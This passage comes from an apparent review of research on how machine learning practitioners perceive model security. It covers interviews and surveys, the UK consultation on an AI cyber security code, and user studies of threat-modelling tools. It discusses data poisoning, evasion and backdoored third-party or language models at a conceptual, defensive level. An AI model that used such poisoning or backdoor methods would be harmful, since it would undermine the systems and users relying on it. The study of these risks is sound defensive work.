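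All four assumed that an attacker has to break into the system. At the bank with the fraud model, a data team that thought this way would guard the server and overlook a customer who varies the amount and timing of payments until one gets past the model.

Mink and colleagues found the same assumption in people whose systems were exposed. One participant's company let clients query its models over the internet, yet the participant thought that only an intruder deep in the company's own systems could use adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). Another, who built models for a bank, expected the security team to stop any attack before it reached the models, but a security team cannot do that if the attacker is a client permitted to query them.

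Interviewees also made these mistakes just after the interviewers had defined adversarial machine learning and given several examples. Only a detailed discussion cleared them up. This suggests that frameworks may not prevent such mistakes, since many define an attack in a sentence or two and readers have nobody to discuss it with.

The confusion has limits, as participants weren't simply using related terms as synonyms. Bieringer and colleagues found that model theft and code theft came up together six times, but membership inference and data breaches only twice, although 11 participants mentioned data breaches.

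Practitioners also took ordinary threats more seriously than attacks on the model itself. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned a conventional defence, such as encryption or passwords, and the other two mentioned no defence at all. Only eight mentioned anything that would hinder an attack on the model, and often they had introduced it for another reason. Several, for example, had people checking the model's output to improve its quality, without realising that this also made poisoning harder. A company that doesn't know these checks are a defence may well remove them to save money.

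Practitioners also confuse attacks with accidents. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, six people who considered evasion relevant did not see it as a security issue, and one suggested that it might be overfitting, where a model has learned its training examples too closely. Five others dismissed evasion by arguing that their training data was sound, though evasion does not alter the training data. This mistake can send a problem to the wrong team. The bank's data scientists might retrain the fraud model after it misses a run of fraudulent payments, when somebody should be looking for the person who made them.

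Some of the same thinking appears in more recent answers. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, asked 12 professionals in security or machine learning how to protect ML systems. Some made specific suggestions, such as filtering training data or hiring people to attack the system. But two believed that companies could avoid attacks through basic security hygiene, and another recommended encrypting data to prevent tampering, which would not stop data from being poisoned at the source.

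### Workflows, not single models

Academic papers on attacks usually study one model in isolation. Of the 15 practitioners Bieringer and colleagues interviewed, 11 described their projects as a sequence of steps, from collecting data to delivering a result. Six mentioned several models or pipelines, and five placed the model inside a larger product. Working this way affects which attacks look plausible.

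To compare research assumptions with practice, the same group later surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their data and models (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*). Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. But 72% of the respondents said that no outsider could access their training data.

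Checking only who can open the training files misses attacks at earlier steps. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, only 47% used no data from public sources, and 10% took more than three-quarters of it from them. An attacker could poison such data before the company downloads it. Nearly half of all respondents also fine-tuned models from third parties, which could already contain a backdoor.

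The percentages may also be the wrong measure for language models. The experiment by Souly and colleagues suggests that an attack may succeed even if the attacker controls only a tiny share of the data.

A similar gap exists for evasion. Many published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 5% of respondents allowed a number in that range. Most allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. The attacks are still relevant, because one that needs 500 queries also works against a system with no limit.

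A weakness of thinking in workflows is vagueness. When Bieringer and colleagues asked one participant to specify a threat, the participant answered, "It's like everywhere." Another said the countermeasures were all in the API, the interface through which other software uses the model, but could give details only after checking the documentation.

In larger organisations, there may be nobody who sees the entire workflow. Mink and colleagues spoke to data scientists who did not know how their data had been collected, and to a data engineer who knew little about how the models would use it. Several participants considered their data safe because it came from inside the company or a client, but did not know whether anyone had protected it. At the bank, the people who store the fraud labels could each assume somebody else had checked them.

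### Which framework designs fit this way of thinking?

None of these researchers showed participants a framework, so whether practitioners can understand one has to be inferred from how participants described their work. A framework ordered by life cycle, like ETSI's standard EN 304 223, should feel natural to people who describe projects step by step, because they can find their own step and read what applies to it.

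Many attacks cross several steps. If an insider at the bank changes fraud labels, the attack begins in data preparation, but the harm appears months later in the live service. A data engineer who reads only about data may not see why the labels matter, and an operator who reads only about deployment may not think to question them. Bieringer and colleagues trace each attack with arrows, and a framework could print such a diagram beside each attack, which would connect the two steps. But the researchers did not expect practitioners to draw attacks this way, and they did not test whether the diagram helps.

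NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile is sensibly designed for readers who start from ordinary security, because it presents what AI changes alongside the measures they already know. But this works only if the drafters spell out the differences. The phrase "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", which some commenters objected to, would confirm the belief that passwords and encryption are enough.

MITRE ATLAS also suits the same readers because it comes close to the searchable collection of attacks on ML systems that Kumar and colleagues had called for. They preferred that it extend MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, so that security analysts could see conventional and ML-specific attacks together.

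The most useful addition might be one line per attack stating what the attacker needs. For evasion, "needs only to send inputs" would correct the most common mistake in the interviews faster than a definition would. NIST's catalogue AI 100-2 already sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge and capabilities, and shorter documents could do the same. Stating what the attacker needs would also help readers rule attacks out. When Grosse and colleagues asked people why an attack did not concern them, the most frequent answer for both poisoning and evasion was that the attacker could not access the data.

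Bieringer and colleagues recommend that standards give information at several levels of detail, so that engineers and non-technical staff can both use it, and that they allow for differences between applications. They also suggest that tools either check ML-specific and conventional security separately or offer countermeasures that address both. A single review of the bank's fraud model could cover both who can log in to change a label and who can influence one without logging in, for instance by disputing a payment.

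### What else gets in the way?

Practitioners lack knowledge of machine learning security partly because they have few places to learn about it. Participants in the study by Mink and colleagues had learned about attacks mainly from research papers, podcasts and blogs. Their employers' security courses covered passwords and phishing, and none had come across the subject in an online course. Three had studied it at university. Each of them could name a threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. One participant reported having to read papers three or four times and wanted them to begin with the basics.

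Other obstacles would remain even if everybody had read and understood a good framework. Time is the plainest. One engineer told Mink and colleagues that projects were squeezed into such short periods that nobody had the energy to develop defences. Another participant, who worked on defence intelligence and was the only one with specialist colleagues, put the cost of adequate protection at three or four very expensive people and millions of dollars a year. (Firms' cost estimates for the UK's code are a separate matter.)

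Some defences also make a model less accurate. One participant said accuracy mattered so much to a bank that the security staff would have to adapt, not the modellers. This is understandable because a slightly less accurate fraud model loses money every day, while the attack it resists may never happen.

Practitioners often expect their tools to handle security. Participants told Mink and colleagues that they would look for a ready-made Python package or a function in their cloud service, but none knew of one. Such packages did exist, and Boenisch and colleagues had listed eight security and privacy libraries in their questionnaire. Only one was known to about half the respondents, and very few had used any of them.

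A more worrying reason for not looking is the belief that the supplier has already taken care of security. Many of the security analysts Kumar and colleagues interviewed assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were inherently secure against attacks on models because large companies had released them. When the survey by Boenisch and colleagues asked what had changed in respondents' ML work after the EU's data protection law took effect, one replied that they had "checked some boxes in AWS", Amazon's cloud service.

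Responsibility for machine learning security is also often unclear. Boenisch and colleagues found workplaces of all sizes where nobody was responsible for securing the models. In the interviews by Mink and colleagues, different people assigned the job to the security programmer, the web developers and the owner of the company. Some did more than their job required, such as the engineer who removed private information from a dataset without being asked, but a company can't rely on employees doing this.

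Newer interviews point to the same organisational problems. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Ten described departments that worked in isolation, ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and ten said they had to have blind faith in other companies' compliance. Thirteen saw a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. The interviews were about trustworthy AI in general, and although six participants worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, none was an ML engineer. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts. The counts are a poor guide to how common the problems are, but they suggest that the problems had not gone away.

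Incentives may matter more than any of this. All 28 organisations in the study by Kumar and colleagues called the security of their AI systems important, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One analyst, whose main worries were targeted phishing emails and malware, called attacks on models "futuristic". Mink and colleagues report that clients rarely ask for protection either. One of their participants had obtained security certificates only to convince big clients that the company cared about data privacy. This is a single case, but it suggests that a voluntary standard might take hold if buyers demanded it in their contracts, because engineers would then have a reason to read it.

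### Were they wrong not to worry?

A company may have no defence against an attack because it has correctly judged that the attack cannot happen to it. In the access survey by Grosse and colleagues, a quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access to their data, model or model outputs, and did not let them query the model. Only 35% allowed the access an outsider would need for evasion without a copy of the model. The figures cover only the access practitioners knew about, so the real exposure may be greater.

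Known incidents are also uncommon. In the earlier survey by Grosse and colleagues, 17% of the 139 participants reported that somebody or something had circumvented one of their AI systems. When asked for details, only five described what the researchers counted as an attack on machine learning, three involving evasion and two poisoning. Two of the evasion cases were image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the participants reporting them doubted that anybody had caused the errors on purpose.

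One of the poisoning cases closely resembles the bank's problem. Employees of a partner company who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. In the same survey, the most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given 14 times, was that nobody outside could reach the data. Blocking outside access would not have prevented this case, because the labelers had access to the data through their job.

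Low incident figures are also meaningful only if someone is checking for attacks. None of the participants Mink and colleagues interviewed monitored their models for attacks. Some watched for falling accuracy or waited for customers to complain, but these methods would probably miss a backdoor or an occasional evasion.

Knowledge seems to change what people do, but perhaps only within limits. In the survey of 139, those who claimed to know about attacks on ML systems reported more protective measures. It is unclear which came first, because people may study a threat after deciding to defend against it. The list of measures was also broad and included documentation and incident plans. In the survey of 271, Grosse and colleagues found no significant link between knowledge of AI security and how much access outsiders had. This may be because access depends on the business. A company that sells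 predictions online has to let customers send queries, however much its engineers know about model theft.

### Do the older findings still hold?

The dates matter because language models have changed both the attacks and the people exposed to them.

| Study | Answers collected | Participants | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | By early 2020 | 28 organisations | No start-ups; many security firms |
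| Boenisch and colleagues | July to October 2020 | 83 practitioners, mostly in Europe | Volunteers for a survey on security |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 2019 according to the paper, probably later | 15 practitioners | Only firms with fewer than 200 employees |
| Grosse and colleagues, first survey | By 2022 | 139 practitioners | Participants rated their own knowledge |
| Mink and colleagues | By 2023 | 21 practitioners | All recruited through one freelancing site |
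| Grosse and colleagues, second survey | April to July 2023 | 271 practitioners | About access, not awareness |
| McCormack and colleagues | By 2025 | 15 professionals | No ML engineers; AI in general |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 2023 or later | 12 professionals | Very small sample |

(The interviews by Bieringer and colleagues can hardly date from 2019, since the researchers held them remotely because of COVID-19.)

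The older rankings of attacks are out of date. The practitioners Kumar and colleagues interviewed worried most about data poisoning, which the researchers thought might be because of what happened to Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The access survey by Grosse and colleagues covered six attacks, none of which was prompt injection. The argument that nobody outside can reach a company's data is also much weaker when the company's assistant reads emails and web pages from strangers.

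The population of practitioners has changed too. Grosse and colleagues excluded people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT, because they wanted practitioners who handled models or data directly. That was reasonable in 2023, but today it would leave out many developers who build products on somebody else's language model and may have less reason than a data scientist to learn how models fail. One participant in the interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, who worked in computer linguistics, said their company could make little use of generated text because people might abuse it. Many companies have since built products around generated text.

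The newest study can't show how much awareness has changed. Kakkad and colleagues studied 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. They reported that people with a background in security worried more about attacks on ML systems, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. But they ran six statistical tests on these 12 people, and a common correction for that many tests lowers the threshold for significance from 0.05 to about 0.008. Only the link with education in privacy (p = 0.001) would meet that threshold, so neither security result (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035) would count as significant.

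The comparison with academia in the paper's title is also loose. The academic group was 15 students, all security enthusiasts, who tried two hacking exercises and answered different questions from the professionals. After the exercises, more of the students saw a connection between machine learning and security. That is encouraging for teachers, but it does not show whether students know more than professionals.

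The organisational findings have probably aged best, because isolated teams and unclear responsibility don't depend on the type of model. McCormack and colleagues heard about both problems. Eleven of their 15 participants also complained of a lack of AI-specific standards for trustworthy AI, although several standards and frameworks existed by the time the study appeared. The participants may not have known about these, or may have found them unsuitable.

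Practitioners probably still confuse machine learning security with ordinary security, though in a new form. David C's impression is that many security professionals take prompt injection for a kind of SQL injection. This resembles the mistakes in the earlier interviews, where people also thought of the attack they already knew. Boenisch's 24% describes 83 volunteers in 2020, so it can't be taken as a figure for the whole profession in 2026.

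## What did readers of the UK's draft code find unclear?

The practitioners in those studies described their work without a framework in front of them. In 2024 the UK government published a draft of its code on the cyber security of AI and asked readers, among other things, whether the roles were right and whether the actions were detailed enough. Publishers of ML security frameworks have rarely asked these questions and counted the answers.

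### Who answered

The consultation ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024. The draft code in DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* had 12 principles and four roles: Developers, System Operators, Data Controllers and End-users. The questionnaire contained 28 closed questions and 22 that invited comments.

Officials replaced the table of role definitions after publication because it contained "some incorrect text", according to the update log on the consultation's web page, the UK government's *Cyber security of AI* (2024). Anyone who had already saved a copy may have commented on the wrong definitions.

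DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the individuals, 44% were cyber security or IT professionals and 20% were academics. The questionnaire also asked organisations whether they developed AI, had adopted it or had no plans to adopt it. DSIT did not publish those answers, so readers cannot tell how many responses came from people who would have to follow the code.

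The percentages also count each response equally, whether it came from a private individual or from techUK, a trade association with over 1,000 member companies. Respondents chose to take part, so they probably had an interest in the subject and time to comment on a government draft. Small firms without a security specialist were unlikely to be among them. Expert respondents may notice more faults than an ordinary reader would, but they can also fill gaps in the text from experience.

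### Agreement on the roles, with reservations

Of the 109 respondents who answered the question about the four roles, 68 (62%) agreed with them, 29% disagreed and 8% did not know. But 65 of those who agreed added a comment, most often to ask for further roles. *Cyber Security of AI Call for views* (Penketh, 2024) gives the response of an expert panel from BCS, the British professional body for IT, which answered "yes" to the four roles and then proposed two more, for society at large and for internal auditors.

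Readers criticised the term "Data Controller" most sharply. In data protection law, it means whoever decides why and how personal data is used. The draft applied it to anyone who controls permissions for the data in an AI system and keeps that data intact, whether or not the data is personal. Members quoted in techUK's *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024) expected considerable confusion, and some wanted to drop the category. DSIT kept the category but renamed it "Data Custodian".

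The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional society for engineers, also found "System Operator" unclear. The IET's *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* points out that people normally take system operators to be end users, and suggests "system integrators" instead. The IET also asked whether the end user of an autonomous farm vehicle would be the driver or the operator. DSIT kept "System Operator", so readers who assume the everyday meaning can still misunderstand the term.

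Members of techUK also could not tell whether End-users had any responsibility for implementing the code. Under the draft's definition, at least in its corrected form, they have none. But the consultation question may have misled people, because it named End-users, in brackets, among the parties "primarily responsible" for implementation.

In its *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024), the accountancy body ACCA asked where a Developer's duties end and a System Operator's begin, since an AI system often connects to other systems with their own developers. It also described a bank that uses a bought-in AI system to detect card fraud and wrongly cancels a customer's card. ACCA treated the customer as an end-user who needs a way to complain, but the draft defines an End-user as somebody who uses the system, which this customer doesn't do.

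DSIT heard similar complaints that "End-user" left out people affected by AI, and it created the role of "Affected entities" for them. It also widened "Developer" to include those who adapt a model.

### Was there enough detail?

DSIT asked whether the actions gave enough detail "to support an increase in" the security of AI models and systems. Of 107 respondents, 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. DSIT wrongly wrote that "a majority" had found the detail sufficient, when those who said yes were only the largest group. Officials may have left out the people who did not know, in which case 48 of 82, or 59%, said yes. But being unable to say whether a text is detailed enough is relevant to how clear it is, so leaving those people out makes the draft look better than the full results do.

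The comments weaken the result further. All 48 or so respondents who said yes also commented, and they most often asked for more detail, including sub-provisions and implementation guidance. The 28 commenters who had said no most often asked for the same thing. The strength of this demand is unclear because DSIT called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of respondents to a question raised it. As few as eight of the 48, or nearly all of them, could have made the request.

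People could say yes and still ask for more because the question set a low bar. A reader might expect the draft to improve security somewhat without knowing how to carry out half of it. techUK took roughly this position, writing that the actions might improve security but lacked the practical advice that a standard needs, such as case studies. The IET thought the actions showed clearly what organisations had to achieve, but expected it to be difficult to make sure they understood what to do. It asked for clear examples of a good outcome.

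DSIT said it would not add sub-provisions, citing support for the existing level of detail and because it did not want to make the code prescriptive. It commissioned an implementation guide instead. The final code does contain several new sub-provisions, so DSIT presumably meant that it would not add step-by-step instructions.

The code became less specific in some places. The draft had required organisations to review their AI security training material at least every six months, and DSIT removed this along with the other fixed periods. It moved a requirement to list attackers' motives and likely routes of attack into the guide. It also cut back the provisions on red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, after some respondents objected that they were too prescriptive. Some readers wanted more instructions, while others thought the existing ones asked too much. One techUK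 member, for example, called the list of attackers' motives overly burdensome.

Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about the code's financial and other effects on them, 62% expected some, 15% did not and 23% did not know. Thirty-five explained their answer. The questionnaire had asked for data, but very few gave figures, so the consultation produced no useful estimate of the cost. Many wrote instead about staff time and capability, and a few about the difficulty of finding experts.

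### Three passages that readers misread

DSIT recorded three places where readers had misunderstood the draft or disagreed about its meaning.

The most serious problem was with Principle 4, "Ensure decisions on user interactions are informed by AI-specific risks". According to DSIT, some respondents misinterpreted its focus, so it changed the title to make clear that the principle is about human responsibility for AI systems. But the draft principle hardly mentioned human responsibility. Its six provisions covered matters such as safeguards on a model's output, limits on the number of queries and warnings about prohibited uses, and they mentioned human oversight only once, as something that organisations "could" use. If human responsibility was the intended subject, readers can't be blamed for missing it. DSIT also rewrote much of the principle's content, so its requirements changed along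 with its title.

Provision 10.1 put several duties into one long sentence. Developers had to tell end-users which aspects of security were the end-users' own responsibility, and also how their data might be used, accessed or stored, all "where possible". DSIT reports that "multiple stakeholders" interpreted the provision's purpose differently, but does not describe their interpretations. One reader might think it called for a security manual and another a privacy notice. The duties also depended on Developers being able to reach end-users, but the company that made the bank's open-weight model does not know who the bank's fraud analysts are. DSIT rewrote the provision with separate requirements for Developers and System Operators.

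The third passage was the recommendation in provision 12.1 that System Operators log all "inputs and outputs". DSIT mentions "some confusion" about these words but doesn't say what confused people. In the bank's case, the input could be only the payment, or it could also include the customer's history and the written instructions that the software sends to the model with the payment. The output could be the model's score or the decision to block the card. An investigator trying to reconstruct an attack would want all of these, but a bank could easily log only the payment and the score.

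Support for the principles did not reflect this confusion. Between 83% and 90% of respondents supported including each one. Principle 4, whose purpose some of them had misread, got 84%, the same as Principle 3. Principles 10 and 12, which contained the other two unclear passages, each got 87%. Few people will oppose a principle on monitoring a system's behaviour, even if they disagree about what they should log under it.

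Officials could detect misreadings by comparing respondents' written comments with what the drafters had meant. This resembles a very loose comprehension test, since nobody asked respondents to explain a provision and DSIT did not publish how many had misread each passage. Officials would not have noticed a respondent who misread a provision but did not comment on it.

### Which problems did the revision fix?

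The individual responses contain many more complaints about wording. The IET thought "assets" could mean anything and that many people would not know what a "prompt" is. It could not tell whether "Secure your supply chain" meant protecting the supply chain or protecting the organisation from it. Penketh's panel wanted to know who the "suitably skilled testers" were, since many people in an organisation do testing. The table shows what happened to some of these complaints.

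| Draft wording | Readers' difficulty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Data Controller" | Means something else in data protection law | New name, "Data Custodian" |
| Data that a system "was controlled on" | Makes no sense; techUK suggested "trained on" | Corrected |
| Hashes, in a list of things to document | A techUK member asked what they were for | New requirement to release hashes so that recipients can verify components |
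| "Suitably skilled testers" | Penketh's panel asked who these were | Recommendation to use independent security testers |
| "Major" system updates | techUK asked what counts as major | Still undefined |
| "System Operator" | Sounds like an end user to the IET | Unchanged |

A simple question led to a useful change to the hashes. The draft listed them among the recommended documentation, but EN 304 223 now has a requirement about them that is one of its easiest to understand and check.

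DSIT also added a scope section, a glossary and a thirteenth principle on the end of a system's life. It added a short pointer to related practices and standards at the start of each principle. It also added Developers to the list of parties to whom Principle 2 mainly applies. techUK had noticed that they were missing.

One of the two faulty cross-references in EN 304 223, on open source, was already in the draft, and none of the responses from techUK, the IET, ACCA and Penketh's panel mentioned it. The other, on securing data, was correct in the draft, so somebody must have introduced the error after the consultation. The two errors therefore arose separately, although the standard alone might suggest that somebody had simply swapped the numbers.

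The revision also created the worst fault in the role definitions, the garbled description of Affected entities as "not directly affected" by AI systems. DSIT wrote this definition in response to the consultation, so the public could not comment on it then. DSIT tested the new version with what it calls "close stakeholders" in industry and government, and the text then went through ETSI and the national standards bodies. For example, the catalogue entry for the Slovenian edition of ETSI's standard records a public enquiry that ended on 30 November 2025. The mistake remained after all these stages. A second, shorter round of comments on the changed passages might have caught it.

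### Did anybody need a new code?

Most of the members who contributed to techUK's response saw no need for a new national code. They argued that much of the draft repeated good practice for any software, which existing standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 already cover. They wanted the government to first encourage organisations to apply those standards to AI, then find the gaps and amend the standards to fill them. They thought a separate code would divide the attention of an already small pool of experts. They also objected to calling the draft a code of practice, because by British convention such a code contains recommendations, and the draft contained requirements, which effectively made it a standard.

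The Local Government Association (LGA), which represents English councils, made a related complaint from the buyer's point of view. Its joint response with two other public-sector bodies described "a cluttered and confusing landscape" of codes and standards for software suppliers. The draft added to the clutter because it also expected organisations to follow the government's codes on software and on cyber governance. But the LGA came to a different conclusion from techUK, welcoming the code and wanting the government to make it mandatory.

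DSIT replied that 80% of the 116 respondents to the question supported its plan for a code followed by a global standard, while 11% opposed it. It promised to keep working with other standards bodies, and defended its choice of ETSI on the grounds that industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. The UK government adds in the introduction to the final code that AI differs from other software in its exposure to threats such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, and in how organisations manage its data.

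The 80% support shows that the plan was popular, but not that existing standards were inadequate. The differences between AI and other software are a better argument, but they justify AI-specific measures, and techUK had already accepted that some would be necessary. The dispute was about whether to put those measures in a separate document.

DSIT's best evidence came from a survey of 350 businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no security practices specifically for AI, and another 13% were unsure. When asked whether they expected particular security features from AI companies, 39% said no and 33% were unsure. General security standards had existed for years, yet these businesses still had no clear idea what to ask for. A short, free document about AI may do better. But businesses that had not thought about AI security were unlikely to look for a code, and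 techUK was right that the government would have to work to raise awareness whatever it published.

### Feedback since publication

Later feedback on the code is limited. In 2025 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law held a workshop on it with people from government, universities and industry. Participants complained of consultation fatigue from being asked for their views on so many standards projects at once. According to the centre's summary, many organisations that already use AI are either unaware of its particular security risks or lack the technical capacity to deal with them. The workshop's rules barred attributing remarks to individuals, so readers cannot tell how many people held these views.

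For DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), the research firm Pye Tait surveyed 50 AI security providers between November 2025 and January 2026. 92% knew of the UK code, but only 48% claimed detailed awareness of it. For the ETSI standard, the figures were 86% and 45%. These companies are a best case, because knowing about such documents is part of their business.

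The figures for the standard are also a little doubtful. ETSI adopted EN 304 223 only after the survey had begun, so some respondents were probably thinking of the earlier technical specification. The survey didn't test anyone's knowledge either. Respondents saw one-line summaries of the principles, and DSIT acknowledges that their answers may not have been fully considered as a result.

The providers who knew of the documents gave them an average of 6.1 out of 10 for likely influence on their own services. Some who gave middling scores found the requirements potentially ambiguous and said that high-level language is not always specific enough to implement. A few AI security providers gave low scores because they knew or understood too little about the code. DSIT reported these comments together with those of 200 software security companies, which had answered questions about a different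 code, so it isn't clear how many of the complaints about ambiguity concerned AI. The complaints do resemble the requests that respondents to the draft had made 18 months earlier. In July 2026, DSIT was still promising to update the UK code "shortly" to match the European standard.

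## Can practitioners apply a framework when they are given one?

Respondents to the UK consultation could call the draft clear without having to use it. A few researchers have given people a document, or a tool built from one, along with a system to protect. The groups were very small, and most of the researchers were testing something they had made themselves.

### Six engineers and a catalogue of attacks

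Fazelnia, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2022), in *Supporting AI/ML Security Workers through an Adversarial Techniques, Tools, and Common Knowledge*, compared people who had a catalogue of attacks, AI/ML ATT&CK, with people who did not. The researchers had built the catalogue themselves from 860 research papers. It describes 102 attacks, 65 defences and 105 tools. Its name echoes MITRE's ATT&CK, but it is separate from MITRE ATLAS.

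Readers search the catalogue by answering a series of questions. An engineer worried about leaks, for example, first chooses attacks that steal private information, then those that target the training data, then those that reveal whether a particular record was in that data. Finally, the engineer specifies how much access the attacker has, and the website lists the matching methods and tools.

Six AI engineers who were not security professionals formed two groups with similar years of experience. Both groups were given the same object recognition system for a self-driving vehicle. They had to list possible attacks and defences across its development, playing the attacker in one round and the defender in another. One group could use only the catalogue, while the other had the internet and three published taxonomies, including a 2019 NIST draft on adversarial machine learning. Each group's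 score is the share of all correct answers that it found.

| Task | Catalogue only | Taxonomies and the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Types of attack | 100% | 75% |
| Types of defence | 100% | 69% |
| Specific attack methods | 39% | 3% |
| Specific defences | 50% | 5% |

The gap is widest for specific methods, but the test favoured the catalogue there. The catalogue names individual methods and links them to papers, while the taxonomies mostly stop at broad types such as poisoning. Fazelnia and colleagues don't explain how they compiled the list of correct answers. If they took it from their own catalogue, only the group given the catalogue had the correct answers in front of them. The scoring also ignored wrong answers, so a participant could have done well by copying every entry that looked relevant.

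The sample is too small to settle much. Even if all three catalogue users had beaten all three of the others, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six people get the catalogue. The paper gives only group figures, so one strong engineer could account for much of the difference. The researchers also chose the case, the rival materials and the scoring for a test of their own product. They fairly describe the results as promising and ask for further studies.

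Listing defences is also only a first step. Someone working on the vehicle would then have to choose a few that don't slow down the system or make it less accurate, and build them. The researchers did not ask participants to do either.

The comparison group comes close to a test of a NIST document. These engineers had NIST's draft and the internet available, yet they missed a quarter of the attack types and nearly a third of the defence types. But nobody recorded how much they used the draft, which was meant to supply a common vocabulary rather than a checklist.

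### A bill of materials that the interviewees never saw

A bill of materials for AI lists the models, data and software that a system contains. With one, the bank could check whether its fraud model was trained on a dataset later found to be poisoned. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors wrote a specification for such lists. They extended SPDX, a format for listing software components, an earlier version of which ISO and IEC had adopted. By the paper's count, the extension has 36 fields, which record details such as the source of the training data and a model's known biases.

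Before the release in 2024, the researchers interviewed ten practitioners from outside the working groups, including a lead data scientist, an engineer at a logistics software company and the chief operating officer of a healthcare software company. They asked 18 questions about how the practitioners traced the parts of an AI system and what they would want from a bill of materials, then compared the answers with the specification. It had a place for everything the practitioners wanted except configuration and deployment details, which the working group had postponed.

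One stated purpose of the interviews was to make sure that outsiders could understand the specification. However, the interviewers did not show anybody the proposed fields, because they wanted to avoid influencing the answers. This was a sensible way to find out what people need, since people who see a list tend to comment on the list, but it means the interviews cannot show whether anybody understood the fields.

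The published comparison gives some reason to doubt that practitioners can apply a framework. Interviewees wanted to record the assumptions behind a dataset, and the only field the researchers matched to this is `datasetNoise`. They matched "hardware" to fields about sensors and energy consumption. If the bank's engineer wanted to record that the training data assumes customers pay in euros, they would be unlikely to look under "noise". As a simple comprehension test, the researchers could have shown the ten practitioners the field names at the end of each interview and asked where they would enter each item.

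Better field names would not remove another obstacle that came up in the interviews. The logistics engineer, who worked at a start-up, said that the company usually gave documentation a low priority and that explanations later took a great deal of time as a result.

A team at a large multinational software company worked with the specification more directly between June and September 2024. Its security architects, data scientists and developers found a matching field in the specification for every item in the company's existing ethics and legal checklists for AI. The specification also covered 60% of the fields in the company's model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model. For models from other suppliers, the team could fill in 40% of the fields automatically. These specialists evidently understood the fields well enough to match them, but the paper does not mention anybody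 checking the matches, or show how well a developer with only an afternoon would do.

### How people read the word "safe"

Practitioners also get security advice from the names and documentation of their tools. Loading a model file downloaded from somebody else may run malicious code, so Keras and PyTorch, two widely used machine learning libraries, have settings that restrict what a model file can do. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about how they interpret these settings.

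The researchers recruited people through social media and professional contacts without telling them that the survey was about security. Of the 62 who completed it, 53 had loaded or shared models, and the results cover only these. Thirty-three worked mainly in machine learning or AI and nine in cybersecurity.

Participants saw four short scripts that load a shared model. Two used Keras and differed only in whether `safe_mode` was on. The other two used PyTorch with `weights_only` on or off. For each script, participants rated their comfort from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort.

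| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about malicious code, off | Worried about malicious code, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Neither rise in comfort is likely to be due to chance (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹ for Keras and 0.005 for PyTorch). Thirty-nine participants also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a sharing website that scans uploads for threats.

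Both settings reduce the risk, so it is reasonable to feel safer with them on, but it is a mistake to think the risk is gone. Digregorio and colleagues found that `safe_mode` does not rule out malicious code, and they quote Google's security team, which wrote that a truly safe mode "isn't really possible" in Python. Yet with `safe_mode` on, 40 of the 44 participants from outside cybersecurity did not list malicious code as a concern.

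In the unprotected scripts, which have the setting turned off, a model file can run any code it contains, so the danger is much the same in Keras and PyTorch. Yet 44 people worried about it in Keras and only 28 in PyTorch, probably because switching off "safe" looks like a warning, while switching off "weights only" looks like a technical detail.

The survey can't prove that the names made the difference. The PyTorch setting also requires users to supply the model's definition separately, possibly by importing shared code, and participants knew this. To isolate the effect of the name, researchers would have to show different groups the same setting under different names. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers call the findings indicative.

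The result should still concern people who write frameworks. A team that takes the guarantee in ETSI's definition of "sanitisation" literally may stop worrying about poisoning once it has cleaned its data, just as the participants stopped worrying about malicious code.

### Threat modelling with help from a tool

Threat modelling means drawing a diagram of a system and working out what an attacker could do to each part. Several researchers have turned the published catalogues into tools or short procedures for threat modelling and tested them on people.

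The most informative trial is in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024). Their tool, ThreatFinderAI, uses MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and a catalogue from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The user draws the system with ready-made symbols for items such as training data or a model. The software looks up each item in the catalogues and suggests threats, and the user decides which to keep.

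Four experts first identified 44 threats to a real platform for sharing and analysing clinical data, without using the tool. Then seven people with no security knowledge watched a video about the tool and used it to analyse the same platform. The experts compared the results with their own. Four of the seven had found all the relevant threats: two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist.

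Von der Assen and colleagues attribute this to knowledge of AI, but the pharmacist had little or none, and a second software graduate with the same theoretical knowledge as the first was not among the four. The researchers also overstate the result when they say that participants identified all potential threats, because three people did not.

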